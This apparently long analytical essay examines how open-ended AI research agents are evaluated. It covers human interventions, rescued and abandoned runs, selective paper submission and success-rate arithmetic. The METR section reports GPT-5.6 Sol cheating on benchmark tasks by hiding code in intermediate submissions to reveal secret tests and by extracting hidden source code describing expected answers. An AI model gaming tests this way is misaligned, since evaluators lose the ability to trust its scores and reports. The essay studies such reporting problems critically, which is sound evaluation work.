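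This looks a lot like the persona agent's five hours of exploration, but the game has a score, so the lack of one can't fully explain narrow exploration. The comparison is imperfect because the agents had to discover which objectives counted.

Advice from an experienced player helped the agents complete 2 to 3.5 more objectives, and a later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more. The agents apparently made better use of other people's lessons than of their own notes.

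Results from newer models have made these findings partly out of date. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, a page that tracks later results, describes a more direct measure of learning. An agent plays ten games, and Epoch AI takes the better of its last two scores. In a separate run, the agent plays only two games, with no chance to practise, and Epoch AI subtracts the better of those two scores from the first figure. In July, the difference was negative or too small to distinguish from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with practice in one version of the test, and other leading models gained two or three.

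Epoch AI reported in October that GPT-6 Astra did even better, getting a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. The best human player had used the same card. Epoch AI has since banned the card because it lets players avoid most of the tactics the test is meant to measure.

Language models' inability to learn from repeated attempts was therefore not permanent. It may still have affected the shadow evaluations, which mostly used Opus 4.8. But better results in the game don't show that newer models would choose better research directions. An agent can play ten complete games and compare them, but it may get only one serious attempt at a research question.

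### Too few ideas, or too much attachment to the first one?

Both expert reviewers thought the agents' first hypotheses in the shadow evaluations were reasonable and interesting. If the agents lacked creativity, it showed only when those hypotheses failed. Kirgis and colleagues compare this to a known weakness of language models, which often fail to question the premise of a request. Models still make mistakes on SimpleBench, a test of trick questions, although they do extremely well on much more technical tests.

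Kanke's results give some support to the creativity explanation. About 44% of the proposed experiments also appeared on lists of obvious follow-ups that the models had written from the paper alone, and only 5% opened a new direction. On one paper, all four larger models started with the same experiment, both as single researchers and as teams. If fresh copies and even different models have the same first idea, starting again may not help much.

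But the models differed a lot. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed two-thirds of the experiments that the AI reviewers considered non-obvious extensions of the original paper. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 proposed far fewer. At least some language models seem capable of original ideas, so the shadow evaluations might have gone differently with another model.

The fixation explanation fits the original detector run well, because the agent reached a conclusion on the first day and defended it for the next five days. It fits the rerun with GPT-5.6 Sol less well, because that agent tried different hypotheses for most of two days and still produced nothing new.

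The 14 restarts in the detector run came close to testing this explanation, because the agent lost some of its memory each time. It never reconsidered its plan after a restart, but its project files still contained the conclusion it had already reached.

A better test would give a fresh copy of the agent the original question and the remaining budget, but hide the first agent's work. If the copy tried the same approaches and gave up again, a lack of ideas would be the more likely cause. If it found something better, the first agent was probably fixated.

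### Lost information and weak scaffolds

The most natural explanation for instruction drift is that agents lose information. Kirgis and colleagues think that important instructions faded as the scaffold compressed the agents' history. OpenAI reports a similar problem in its earlier models, which sometimes mistook guidance for a new goal and lost sight of the original request. It says that GPT-6 Astra does this less, and that an experimental feature lets Astra search earlier messages for a requirement or test result it didn't write down. These are a developer's claims about its own product, but they suggest that OpenAI considered the problem worth fixing.

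The board game provides a more direct test. Epoch AI ran five models at two settings. One compressed the history at 250,000 tokens, and the other waited until it filled about 90% of the model's maximum. If compression did most of the damage, the models should have scored higher with the later setting. Four of the five scored higher with the earlier one:

| Model | Effect of compressing earlier on the score |
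|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +13.3 percentage points |
| Claude Opus 5 | +4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +3.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | −11.9 |

The result is evidence against the view that agents fail simply because compression removes information they need, though some of the smaller differences may be noise. It doesn't mean that long runs are harmless, because a very long history may confuse a model even if nothing is missing from it.

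The quality of an agent's notes may matter more than the amount of text it can see. An outside audit of the board-game test found that agents' notes contained contradictions and were full of irrelevant anecdotes. The auditors suggested making the agents reorganize their notes regularly. Epoch AI refused because it wants to measure whether agents do this without being told.

Repeating the instructions also doesn't seem to be enough. In the rerun of the detector experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol read a file containing nearly all of its instructions on every turn, but it still spent its money too quickly and submitted a badly formatted paper.

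A better scaffold might make agents explore more widely. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2025) compared three agents on eight scored machine-learning problems. An agent that tested many different ideas did better than one that kept refining a single approach, and a greater variety of ideas was associated with larger improvements. But the agent that refined a single approach, Claude Code, also often stopped before it had finished, so a lack of variety may not explain its lower scores.

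Other attempts to improve scaffolds have achieved less. Kanke's teams consisted of four copies of the same model. Two proposed experiments, one critiqued them, and a leader made the final selection. On average, 2.67 of a team's five experiments were sound, valuable and new, compared with 2.00 for a single researcher. This difference was too uncertain to show that teams are better. Teams also cost more, at $23.90 per paper instead of $15.30. Epoch AI tried Claude Code and Codex on the board game in a few informal experiments and saw no significant improvement.

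The scaffold probably contributed to the missed budgets and forgotten rules, since software can track a deadline or reject a paper that is too long. The detector agent's mistake of treating six failures as proof of impossibility seems harder to prevent with software alone. A scaffold could force the agent to keep exploring, but something would still have to judge whether the next idea was any good.

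### Do agents know how fast they work?

Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents misjudge time because they learned from text written by people. A tired researcher with a finished paper might sensibly submit it seven hours before the deadline. An agent could read and revise the paper hundreds of times in those hours, but it doesn't seem to account for this. Agents also stop early on scored tasks. In PostTrainBench, a benchmark that gives agents a fixed time to improve small language models, people had to prompt GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped early, according to the leaderboard.

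GPT-5.6 Sol's opposite failure is consistent with this explanation, because an agent that can't judge its own speed could spend its money in two days as easily as it could leave most of it unused. But bad time estimates don't explain why the persona agent skipped two of the three methods in its first five hours. If it had only worked faster than expected, it would have compared all three and finished early.

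Evaluators could easily test this explanation by telling an agent how many experiments and revisions similar agents complete in an hour, then checking whether it plans differently. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time alone would have helped the agents.

More reasoning within each step helped somewhat. In the pilot runs, Opus 4.8 worked without extended reasoning, and it skimmed the literature, wrote much worse papers and finished within a few days. With extended reasoning, it searched and wrote better, but the same five failures remained.

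### Can developers train better judgment?

Developers can easily train a model on a task if a program can check the answer, because they can run the task many times and reinforce whatever succeeds. This would explain why the agents were so good at fixing broken machines but so bad at choosing a research direction. Epoch AI similarly takes the July results from the board game as evidence that models remain limited by what they trained on.

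This explanation is hard to test because it can fit almost any result. We can always say that the tasks an agent fails were unlike its training and that the ones it completes resembled something in it. AI companies don't publish enough about their training data for outsiders to check. A better test is to train a model on choices of research direction and see whether it improves.

*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) reports such an experiment. A model had to choose the better direction in the middle of a long task, before the outcome was known. The researchers labelled the better direction using the outcomes of earlier attempts. During training, they gave a "teacher" an example of the better-supported choice and trained a "student" to make the same judgment without the example. The student's judgment improved on new tasks. When it advised another agent on which direction to take, that agent's success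 rate rose from 14.6% to 33.7%.

This suggests that poor choices of direction cause many failures and that training can correct some of them. It also shows that training and scaffolding aren't sharply distinct, since the improvement came from adding a trained adviser to the system. But the method needs tasks with recorded outcomes, and on the detector question, nobody could say which direction was better until an expert had read the finished paper.

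Human opinion could fill part of that gap. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) used feedback from the scientific community to train models to judge and propose research ideas. The paper argues that later studies are more likely to reuse and extend work that matches the community's taste, and it concludes from its results that models can learn this taste. Such feedback might help an agent choose a more promising question. It is less useful for deciding when to abandon an approach, because the published record consists mostly of finished projects, and it can take years to learn whether others will build on a paper.

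## How does human help change what a result shows?

An agent's success with human help supports a narrower claim than a success without it. People stepped in during both shadow evaluations, although nobody advised either agent on its research question. Few evaluators want a software bug to end a run that has cost thousands of dollars, and a researcher who uses an agent at work cares more about finishing the task than about a clean measurement.

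A human intervention is anything a person does during a run that changes what the agent does next or is able to do. A rescue is an intervention that keeps a run going when it would otherwise have stopped or failed. To find out what agents can do alone, evaluators need the unaided success rate, which is the share of all attempts that succeed without human intervention.

### Six kinds of help

Whether help spoils a result depends on the ability under test. A person who restarts a crashed machine takes nothing away from a test of research judgment, but the same restart would ruin a test of whether agents can maintain their own machines. For open-ended research, the main kinds of help compare as follows:

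| What the person supplies | Example | What a good result still shows | What it no longer shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access or a repair | A password, or a patch for a crashing scaffold | The agent can do the research once its tools work | The agent can run unattended |
| More time | A later deadline | What the agent can do with the larger budget | The agent can finish within the original limit |
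| A prompt to continue | A message that time remains | How well the agent works if something keeps it going | The agent can judge when to stop |
| A request to rewrite | A request for clearer prose | The quality of the experiments | The agent notices when readers can't follow it |
| A correction of the research direction | Advice to drop a failing approach | The agent can carry out a plan | The agent can choose an approach or abandon one |
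| The choice of which output to keep | A person picks the best of five drafts | The agent can sometimes produce such work | The agent does so reliably, or recognizes its own best work |

In borderline cases, evaluators can ask whether a simple program could have given the same help without reading the research. A program can renew a password, move a deadline or send a message whenever an agent stops. Evaluators could add that program to the scaffold and then claim autonomy for the model and scaffold together. No simple program can tell an agent that its hypothesis is a dead end. A request to rewrite a draft can be either kind of help. Evaluators could send one to every agent automatically, but a person who sends it after struggling to read a bad draft has made a judgment that the agent failed to make.

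Human help weakens a claim about open-ended research most when it corrects the agent's direction, because such a test is mostly meant to measure how well the agent chooses a direction itself. Agent Laboratory, a 2025 system included in Kirgis and colleagues' survey of earlier work, lets people give feedback between the literature review, the experiments and the writing. If it produces a good paper, part of the credit may belong to the person who told it which result to pursue.

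Short descriptions of a project can leave out human help that mattered. The company Intology reported that a paper by its system Zochi had been good enough for the main proceedings of ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing. Kirgis and colleagues write in their main text that people only helped to prepare the manuscript, but their table of earlier work also lists human help with internal review and with the rebuttal, where authors answer the reviewers' objections. A rebuttal can change the decision, and writing a good one requires understanding the research.

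People can also help before a run starts. This can have the same effect as an intervention, though it falls outside the definition above. In the shadow evaluations, the team only made scaffold changes that would suit machine-learning research in general. Even so, the team supplied some research judgment through the 48-hour exploration rule, although the agents didn't follow it.

### Could the help have changed the shadow evaluation grades?

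Kirgis and colleagues report three interventions: the scaffold repair, the 24-hour extension and a request to make the papers more readable. They also gave the agents credentials and set up the code repository.

Both papers failed, so any help that raised their grades would strengthen the finding, since agents that fail with help would presumably have failed without it. The finding would be weaker only if an intervention made the papers worse. The detector paper got the lowest possible overall score, 1 out of 6, so no intervention can have raised it. The persona paper got a 2, so help added at most one point.

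Without the scaffold repair, OpenClaw would have kept crashing and the agents might never have submitted a paper, so the repair clearly helped. But the agents may still have done worse than they would have with a scaffold that worked properly, because they lost some of what they had learned at each reset. Over the six days, the detector run had 14 resets, about one every ten hours, and the persona run had five, about one every 29 hours. A reset could have helped by freeing an agent from a bad plan, but neither agent used one to start again. So if the resets changed the grades at all, they probably lowered them, though the similar failures in the Codex rerun suggest that the effect was small.

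The repair also complicates the claim in the paper's abstract that the agents did all of the engineering "without human help", since the results section reports that the team had to patch the scaffold by hand. The claim holds if the scaffold is considered laboratory equipment, but it needs an exception for the patch if the agent is considered to be the model and scaffold together. The patch matters little when judging the agents' research, but it matters to anyone who plans to leave such a system running for a week.

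The team granted the extension to see the best the agents could do. Both agents had submitted drafts listing what they would do with more time. But the detector agent had stopped before its original deadline, so it was not short of time then, and the extension was largely a prompt to continue. The extension came with no advice, and the agents had already identified shortcomings in their drafts.

The extra day probably made little difference to the grades, since the persona agent's new method failed and the detector agent's referee still rejected the final draft. More revision could have made the papers slightly worse by adding caveats, but the main flaws were there before the extension.

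The request for a rewrite gave the agents the most information about the quality of their work. The team found the original papers inscrutable and asked for more accessible versions. The agents did the rewriting, so the final prose is still evidence of how well they write when asked to be clear, but not that they would have seen the problem themselves. They had some warning, since the persona agent had criticized "a 40-line hedged block that argues with hypothetical reviewers" in its final self-review.

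Viet Nguyen and David Africa read the papers after the rewrite and still complained about the writing. Africa gave the persona paper the lowest possible score for clarity, so the rewrite can't have raised that score. It may have raised the detector paper's clarity score from 1 to 2. The rewrite might also have introduced the contradiction between the detector paper's main text and an appendix, if the agent simplified one and left the other alone. Comparing the drafts would show whether the contradiction was already there. The rewrite came after the experiments, so it could not have fixed the weak evidence behind both papers.

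### Telling an agent to keep going

Kirgis and colleagues cite GPT-5.5 on PostTrainBench as another case of an agent stopping early. Prompts kept it working but didn't tell it how to train a model, so its score is good evidence that it can do the training. But the score is poor evidence of what a user would get by leaving GPT-5.5 to run overnight, because without the prompts it might stop after an hour. Someone has to decide whether to stop or use the remaining time to improve the result, and the agents in the shadow evaluations often got that decision wrong.

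Software can also decide that an agent should keep working. In the Codex rerun, a loop made the agent continue whenever it stopped early. This didn't require a person, so the result reflects the performance of GPT-5.6 Sol together with the loop. But the loop could do nothing else, and it didn't improve how the agent spent its money.

Continuation prompts also affect comparisons between models. Suppose two agents are equally good at training, but both tend to stop after a third of their time. If a person prompts only one of them to continue, it will probably score higher, and the leaderboard will show a difference in skill that doesn't exist. Evaluators can avoid this by applying the same prompting rule to every agent. They can also save the trained model each time an agent stops, then publish its scores from the first stop and from the end. The first score would measure what the agent does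 alone, and the difference would show how much prompting raised the score.

### How to count a rescued run

An illustrative example, with invented numbers, shows how much the treatment of rescues can matter. An agent attempts 100 tasks. It succeeds at 30 unaided, succeeds at 35 after a person helps, and fails at 35. Evaluators could report any of three success rates:

| Treatment of the 35 rescued runs | Calculation | Success rate |
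|---|---|---|
| Ignore the help and count them as successes | 65 of 100 | 65% |
| Count them as failures | 30 of 100 | 30% |
| Drop them from the data | 30 of 65 | 46% |

None of these is necessarily the rate the agent would have achieved if nobody had helped. Some of the rescued runs might have recovered by themselves, because a person may step in just before the agent finds its own mistake. If $q$ is the share of rescued runs that would have recovered, the rate without any help is

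$$\frac{30 + 35q}{100}.$$

This is 30% if none would have recovered and 65% if all of them would have, so the true figure lies somewhere between. (The calculation assumes that help never ruined a run. If a person's bad advice caused some of the 35 failures, the rate without help could be even higher than 65%.)

Dropping the rescued runs assumes that, without help, they would have succeeded as often as the others, or 46% of the time. That is usually too generous, because people tend to step in when a run is going badly. If one in five of the rescued runs would have recovered on its own, the overall success rate without help would be 37%.

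Evaluators can measure $q$ by saving a copy of the run whenever a person is about to help and letting the copy continue alone. Suppose they do this for ten of the 35 rescued runs, chosen at random, and two of the copies succeed. The best estimate of the success rate without help is then 37%. With only ten copies, the range consistent with the result is still wide, at roughly 31% to 49%, but it is much narrower than 30% to 65%, and more copies would narrow it further.

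An agent's unaided success rate also depends on how quickly people step in. A supervisor who corrects the agent after ten minutes will rescue many runs that would have recovered without help. One who waits five hours will rescue fewer runs, most of them truly stuck, so the same agent would have a higher unaided success rate.

### OpenAI's internal success rates

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a post from 6 September 2026, gives some of the few published figures on how often agents need help in real AI research. The figures come from measuring how the company's own staff use coding agents. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention.

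This figure covers only successes, so it doesn't show how often agents succeed alone. If half of all such tasks succeeded, for example, fewer than a quarter would be unaided successes. It also counts all help alike, whether a researcher corrected a serious error, sent a password or had a new idea about what they wanted. OpenAI treats the figure as a sign that agents still need a lot of steering. That seems right for many of the tasks, but an agent that received help may not have needed it.

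A second post with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) from 18 November, covers success without help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without human intervention in October, up from 13% in March. For two-to-four-hour tasks, the rate rose from 23% to 46%. These rates appear to use the stricter count, which gave 30% in the example above.

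Combining the figures from the two posts may not give a valid count of the tasks that succeeded with help, because OpenAI updated its method for November, as Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

The September post says OpenAI estimated success by having an AI agent judge whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI excluded tasks whose outcomes the agent could not determine, and sorted the rest by an estimate of how long a person would have needed. Its graph of success rates omits any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. The company warns that such measures are "complex to develop and validate".

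Leaving out uncertain outcomes can raise or lower the success rate. Suppose 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 30 clearly fail and 30 are uncertain. Without the uncertain ones, the success rate is 57%, but the true rate could be anything from 40% to 70%. The exclusion probably also removes more of the open-ended work, because it is much harder to tell whether an analysis was insightful than whether a program runs or a training job has crashed. OpenAI also found that high-level planning accounted for only a tiny part of what its agents wrote, so the figures mostly describe other work.

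Even a reliable classifier can miss help that comes after the agent has finished. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that seemingly complete work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. If a researcher repairs the code the next day, the agent didn't do the job alone, even though no one intervened during the run.

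### When researchers change what they delegate

OpenAI warns that the rise between March and October may partly reflect a change in the tasks its researchers give to agents. Such a change could have a large effect because success rates vary so much by type of work. The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) lists rates of 79% for monitoring training runs, 72% for answering technical questions, 29% for building environments to train and test models, and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

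Suppose researchers delegate only two kinds of work, monitoring and writing code to run finished models, and the agents' success rates stay at 79% and 25%. If monitoring makes up a fifth of the tasks, the overall rate is

$$0.2 \times 79\% + 0.8 \times 25\% \approx 36\%.$$

If monitoring grows to half of the tasks, the overall rate rises to 52%, although the agents are no better at any type of task. An evaluator can remove this effect by applying the later success rates to the earlier mix of tasks, which here would give 36% in both periods.

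OpenAI's September post gives some reason to take this seriously. Between January and August, its researchers used agents more for every kind of work, with notable increases in several, including technical help and monitoring, the two that agents now do best. But the post's figures are for the amount of text agents produced on tasks of all lengths, so they can't show how the mix of work changed among tasks of two to four or four to eight hours.

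The mix of tasks can also shift toward harder ones. OpenAI reports that its researchers increasingly delegate higher-level and longer tasks. Sorting tasks by length corrects for part of this, but researchers may also hand over harder tasks of the same length as they come to trust the agents. The published rates would then understate the improvement. The rate for the longer tasks nearly tripled, and only a large change in the mix could produce that without any improvement in the agents. It remains uncertain how much of the rise is due to better agents.

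Researchers may also have changed how closely they watch. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of them sometimes ran at least four agents at once, and over a tenth sometimes ran at least 16, which leaves less time to correct each agent. In the example with 100 tasks, suppose people stop helping altogether, and one in five of the runs they would have rescued succeeds without them. The unaided success rate rises from 30% to 37%, while total successes fall from 65 to 37. A chart of unaided success would show progress, although the agents had not improved and the researchers were getting less done. Nothing in the published figures suggests that this happened at OpenAI on such a scale, but publishing the success rate with help alongside the unaided rate would rule it out.

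### Should a test forbid all help?

Banning human help gives the cleanest measure of autonomy, but an agent can then fail for reasons unrelated to research. With no help allowed, the OpenClaw bug could have ended both shadow evaluations before there was a paper to grade. Critics could then have dismissed the failures by blaming a broken tool.

Naam tried to correct for this problem in OpenAI's data by raising the success rates to make up for tool errors and for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible. Even after this correction, he estimates that agents reached an 80% success rate only on tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes. Nobody knows exactly how many failures to excuse, but he finds that this uncertainty doesn't change his overall conclusions. Broken tools therefore don't seem to be the main reason agents fail at long tasks.

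If a test allows any help, people can supply the missing skill without noticing. On the detector question, advice to retrain the last part of the PFN would have given away the human authors' idea. A much vaguer remark could also have changed the result. If someone had told the agent on the second day that six failed signals prove very little and that it should go back to exploring, they would have done the backtracking for it. The agent might then have written a better paper, and anyone who read only that paper would have credited the agent with judgment it didn't have.

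The right rule also depends on why people want the result. A company deciding whether to buy agents may care most about success with help, since its staff will be there anyway. If each of the 35 rescues in the example took ten minutes, people spent less than six hours in total to complete 35 more tasks, which is well worth it if each task would have taken a person half a day. A forecaster who wants to know whether AI systems could soon do research without people needs the unaided rate. Kirgis and colleagues chose a case in between, in which researchers hand over a whole project and judge what comes back, an arrangement that allows for repairs but not for advice halfway through.

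A sensible compromise is to decide before the run which kinds of help to allow. Evaluators could permit repairs to anything outside the agent's control, give every agent the same message whenever it stops early, and forbid comments on the research. If someone gives forbidden help, the run can continue, but the evaluators should separately grade the last version of the work from before that help.

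### What an intervention log should record

Readers can judge the effect of help only if they know what the person saw and did. A note that the team "provided support" could describe anything from a new password to the central idea of the paper. An entry for the extension in the detector run might look like this, based on the account by Kirgis and colleagues:

| What to record | Entry |
|---|---|
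| Time | About 119 hours into the run, 63 minutes before the original deadline |
| State of the run | The agent had finished, and its referee had given the paper a "weak reject" |
| Reason for the help | The team wanted to see the best the agent could do |
| What the agent had asked for | It had listed what it would do with more time |
| What the team supplied | 24 more hours |
| Advice about the research | None |
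| Whether other agents got the same help | The persona agent got the same extension |
| What would have happened otherwise | The existing draft would have been final |
| What happened next | The agent revised the paper and got another "weak reject" |

The log should also include the exact wording of any message, since a small change can turn a prompt to continue into advice. For example, adding "to find a stronger result" to "You have 24 hours left" suggests to the agent that its current result is too weak. If evaluators save a copy of the run just before each intervention, others can test what the agent would have done without help. Evaluators should also record how much human time the help took. They should include any requests they refused, because asking for help at the right moment shows some judgment even if nobody answers.

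## How do abandoned projects and discarded runs change a result?

An intervention log covers only the runs that evaluators keep, but a success rate also depends on the attempts that are never graded. An abandoned project is a line of research or a whole run that the agent or the people running it give up before it is graded. Its effect on the reported result depends on who gave it up and whether they kept a record.

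### Dropping an idea, stopping a run and discarding a run

An agent that drops a weak idea and spends the rest of its budget on a better one is doing normal research. AI Scientist-v2, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI built with university researchers, relies on this. It runs several versions of an experiment in parallel, uses a language model to compare their results and plots, and mostly extends the promising versions (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, *The AI Scientist-v2*, 2025). The work has four stages, from a first prototype to the final checks, and only the best version goes on to the next stage. The system's predecessor built each change on the one before, which often led to short-sighted experiments.

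A paper can still mislead readers if it mentions only the idea the agent kept. Suppose an agent tests ten variants of a method, and none of them helps, but some look better than others because of random noise. On average, the best of the ten will seem to beat the original method by about 1.5 standard deviations of that noise. AI Scientist-v2 reruns its selected experiments with new random seeds and reports the mean and the spread, which removes much of this luck. But if the reruns use the same test data, they can't correct for a variant that happens to suit those data. A careful paper therefore also lists what the agent tried and dropped.

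An agent can also stop a whole run while it still has money and time. Stopping early is sensible if more work is unlikely to help, and it doesn't distort the success rate as long as evaluators count the run as an attempt that produced nothing.

When people discard a run or never submit its paper, readers don't learn that the attempt took place, so the success rate looks higher than it is. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who made this complaint about AI results in mathematics in a 2026 lecture: "Successes are announced and failures are not."

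### Three papers from AI Scientist-v2

In 2025, the developers of AI Scientist-v2 sent three of its papers to "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", an ICLR conference workshop that invites negative results. The workshop's organisers and the conference leadership had agreed to the experiment. The workshop reviewed 43 papers, and the reviewers knew that some came from an AI system but not which ones.

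One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the workshop's average acceptance threshold and in roughly the top 45% of submissions. The other two scored below the threshold. The team withdrew the successful paper, as agreed beforehand, so the organisers never gave it a final review. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) acknowledges that the organisers could in theory have rejected it at that stage. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which the team later published in Nature, reports that they would in all likelihood have accepted it.

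The paper tested a training penalty meant to help neural networks combine familiar parts in new ways. The penalty did not significantly improve results and sometimes made them worse. Reviewers liked the clear account of a negative result but wanted a better explanation of why the method should have worked.

People chose the papers but did not edit them. According to Sakana AI's post, the team gave the system a broad topic and picked the three papers the team considered best, taking quality and diversity into account. The Nature article describes more selection, with people selecting the most promising outputs at every stage, starting with the ideas. The criteria it lists are whether the idea suited the workshop, whether the code ran and correctly implemented the idea, and whether the formatting was correct.

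Neither the main text of the Nature article nor the post gives the number of papers the system generated. Lu and colleagues argue that without the filtering, the system would still have produced the same three papers, along with others and at a higher total cost. That is a good defence of the claim that the system can write such a paper, but readers still can't tell how often it succeeds. If the team had picked its three papers from 30, and none of the other 27 was good enough, the success rate would be one in 30 (3%) instead of one in three (33%). Even a count of finished papers would understate the number of attempts, because people had already removed some ideas before the system tested them.

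The check on the code matters most, because Lu and colleagues list incorrect implementations among the system's common failures. A person who removes papers with this fault supplies judgment the system lacks, so anyone who ran the system without that person would get a worse set of papers.

The workshop was also easier to get into than the main conference, accepting 70% of submissions compared with 32%. If three ordinary submissions each had a 70% chance of acceptance, at most one would get in 22% of the time. One acceptance in three therefore doesn't show that the system's selected papers were better than the average human submission, and they may have been worse. The team's own reviewers thought one of the papers met the workshop's standard and none met the main conference's.

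Average scores better reflect the system's typical work. Lu and colleagues had an automated reviewer grade papers that the system wrote with different models, and with recent models the average came close to the borderline for a workshop. But the reviewer was lenient. In a test on ICLR papers from 2025, it accepted about half of those that the conference had rejected.

### Zochi and the higher bar

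A paper by Intology's system Zochi was accepted to the main proceedings of ACL 2025, which are much harder to get into than a workshop. People helped prepare and defend the paper. In their summary, Kirgis and colleagues don't report how many papers Zochi wrote, how many Intology submitted, or who chose the one that was accepted. They warn that a developer can submit many papers and announce only the acceptances, but they don't accuse Intology of doing so.

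Neither case shows that an agent can get a paper into a main conference by itself. AI Scientist-v2 wrote its paper without human edits, but people selected the paper and the acceptance standard was low. Zochi met a high standard, but with human help.

Another group made a weaker claim after submitting partly AI-written manuscripts to a track for short papers at ICLR 2025. According to Sakana AI, people wrote the related work section, polished the language and corrected the citations. On average, the reviewers recommended rejection, but the track, which aims to be inclusive, accepted the papers. Sakana AI was comparing this work with its own, so it had an interest in pointing out the differences.

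### How many papers does it take to get one accepted?

Suppose each of a system's papers has a 10% chance of acceptance. If the developer submits seven of them and the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one acceptance is

$$1 - 0.9^7 \approx 52\%.$$

The next table compares this weak system with a much stronger one, whose papers each have a 50% chance.

| Papers submitted | Weak system gets at least one acceptance | Strong system gets at least one acceptance | Strong system's chance divided by weak system's |
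|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% | 5.0 |
| 3 | 27% | 88% | 3.2 |
| 7 | 52% | 99% | 1.9 |
| 20 | 88% | almost 100% | 1.1 |

The last column shows how strongly "at least one acceptance" suggests that the system is strong. It is good evidence after a single submission but almost useless after 20, because both systems would nearly always have an acceptance by then. A reader who doesn't know the number of submissions can't tell which row applies.

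The calculation assumes that a system's papers don't share weaknesses. If they do, seven submissions give the weak system less than a 52% chance, because a reviewer who dislikes one paper will probably dislike the rest. A developer could also send one rejected paper to several conferences until a committee accepts it, and this could work because committees often disagree.

AI Scientist-v2 reports its submissions well. The team agreed with the organisers to submit three papers, to avoid overburdening the reviewers, and reported all three outcomes. The team also states that it submitted to no other venue. Readers know how many papers went to reviewers, but not how many the team chose not to submit.

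### Twenty runs, three success rates

The same problem arises when evaluators run the tests themselves. Suppose an agent makes 20 runs, of which six succeed, eight fail and someone abandons the other six before they finish.

| Treatment of the six abandoned runs | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 6 of 14 | 43% |
| Count them as failures | 6 of 20 | 30% |
| Assume that all would have succeeded | 12 of 20 | 60% |

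How evaluators should count an unfinished run depends on why it ended. If a data centre lost power, the run isn't evidence about the agent's ability, so they can drop it or, better, repeat it. If a person stopped the run to save money because the agent was repeating itself without making progress, it should count as a failure. Suppose two of the six unfinished runs lost power and the other four were stopped for lack of progress. Dropping the two that lost power leaves 6 successes in 18 runs, or 33%.

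A loose rule for abandoned runs can also change which agent ranks higher. Suppose a second agent has eight successes, 12 failures and no abandoned runs, for a success rate of 40%. The first agent beats it with 43% if evaluators drop abandoned runs, but loses with 30% if they count those runs as failures.

If people see the results before deciding which runs to discard, they can easily find an excuse to drop a bad one, since most long runs have some technical problem. Evaluators can prevent this by writing down in advance which events make a run invalid, then applying the same rule to successful runs.

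### METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

The effect can be large in practice. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a person takes, that a model completes half the time. METR had to decide how to handle cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

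| Treatment of attempts with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | What the estimate measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | How well the model completes tasks within the rules |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | How well it does when METR detects no cheating |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given | How well it gets a passing result by any means |

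The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, even though each row covers the same model behaviour. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of Opus 4.6.

Discarding the attempts removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks, so METR had to estimate performance on long tasks mostly from shorter ones. This is why the interval is so wide, with an upper end of more than five years of full-time work.

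The usual rule's estimate of 11.3 hours may understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve honestly some of the tasks it cheated on. METR thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Evaluators could learn more by closing the loopholes and repeating the same tasks.

METR doesn't regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It concluded from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. That conclusion fits the lowest estimate much better than the highest.

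Whole evaluations can also go unpublished. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR reports that it changed none of its conclusions in response, but acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. If a company uses such a right, readers lose the results and may never know the test took place.

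### Two, five or 17 of 68 problems

FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch AI released in September 2026, avoids much of this uncertainty by fixing the list of problems in advance. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website on Paul Erdős's problems, chose 68 conjectures from the site's 652 unsolved problems for their interest and difficulty. An agent must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a formal language that lets a program check every step. The conjectures are therefore scored tasks rather than open-ended ones, but the benchmark is a good example of how to report attempts.

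Five models each got one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and different scaffold settings. Over all its attempts, Astra solved five conjectures at least once. It solved numbers 74 and 126 every time, number 1 in two of four attempts, and numbers 548 and 571 in one of three attempts each.

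| Result | What counts | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 68 (3%) | One attempt per conjecture, within $300 | What to expect from a single attempt at a fixed price |
| 5 of 68 (7%) | At least one success in any of Epoch AI's attempts | What Astra can sometimes do with more money and several tries |
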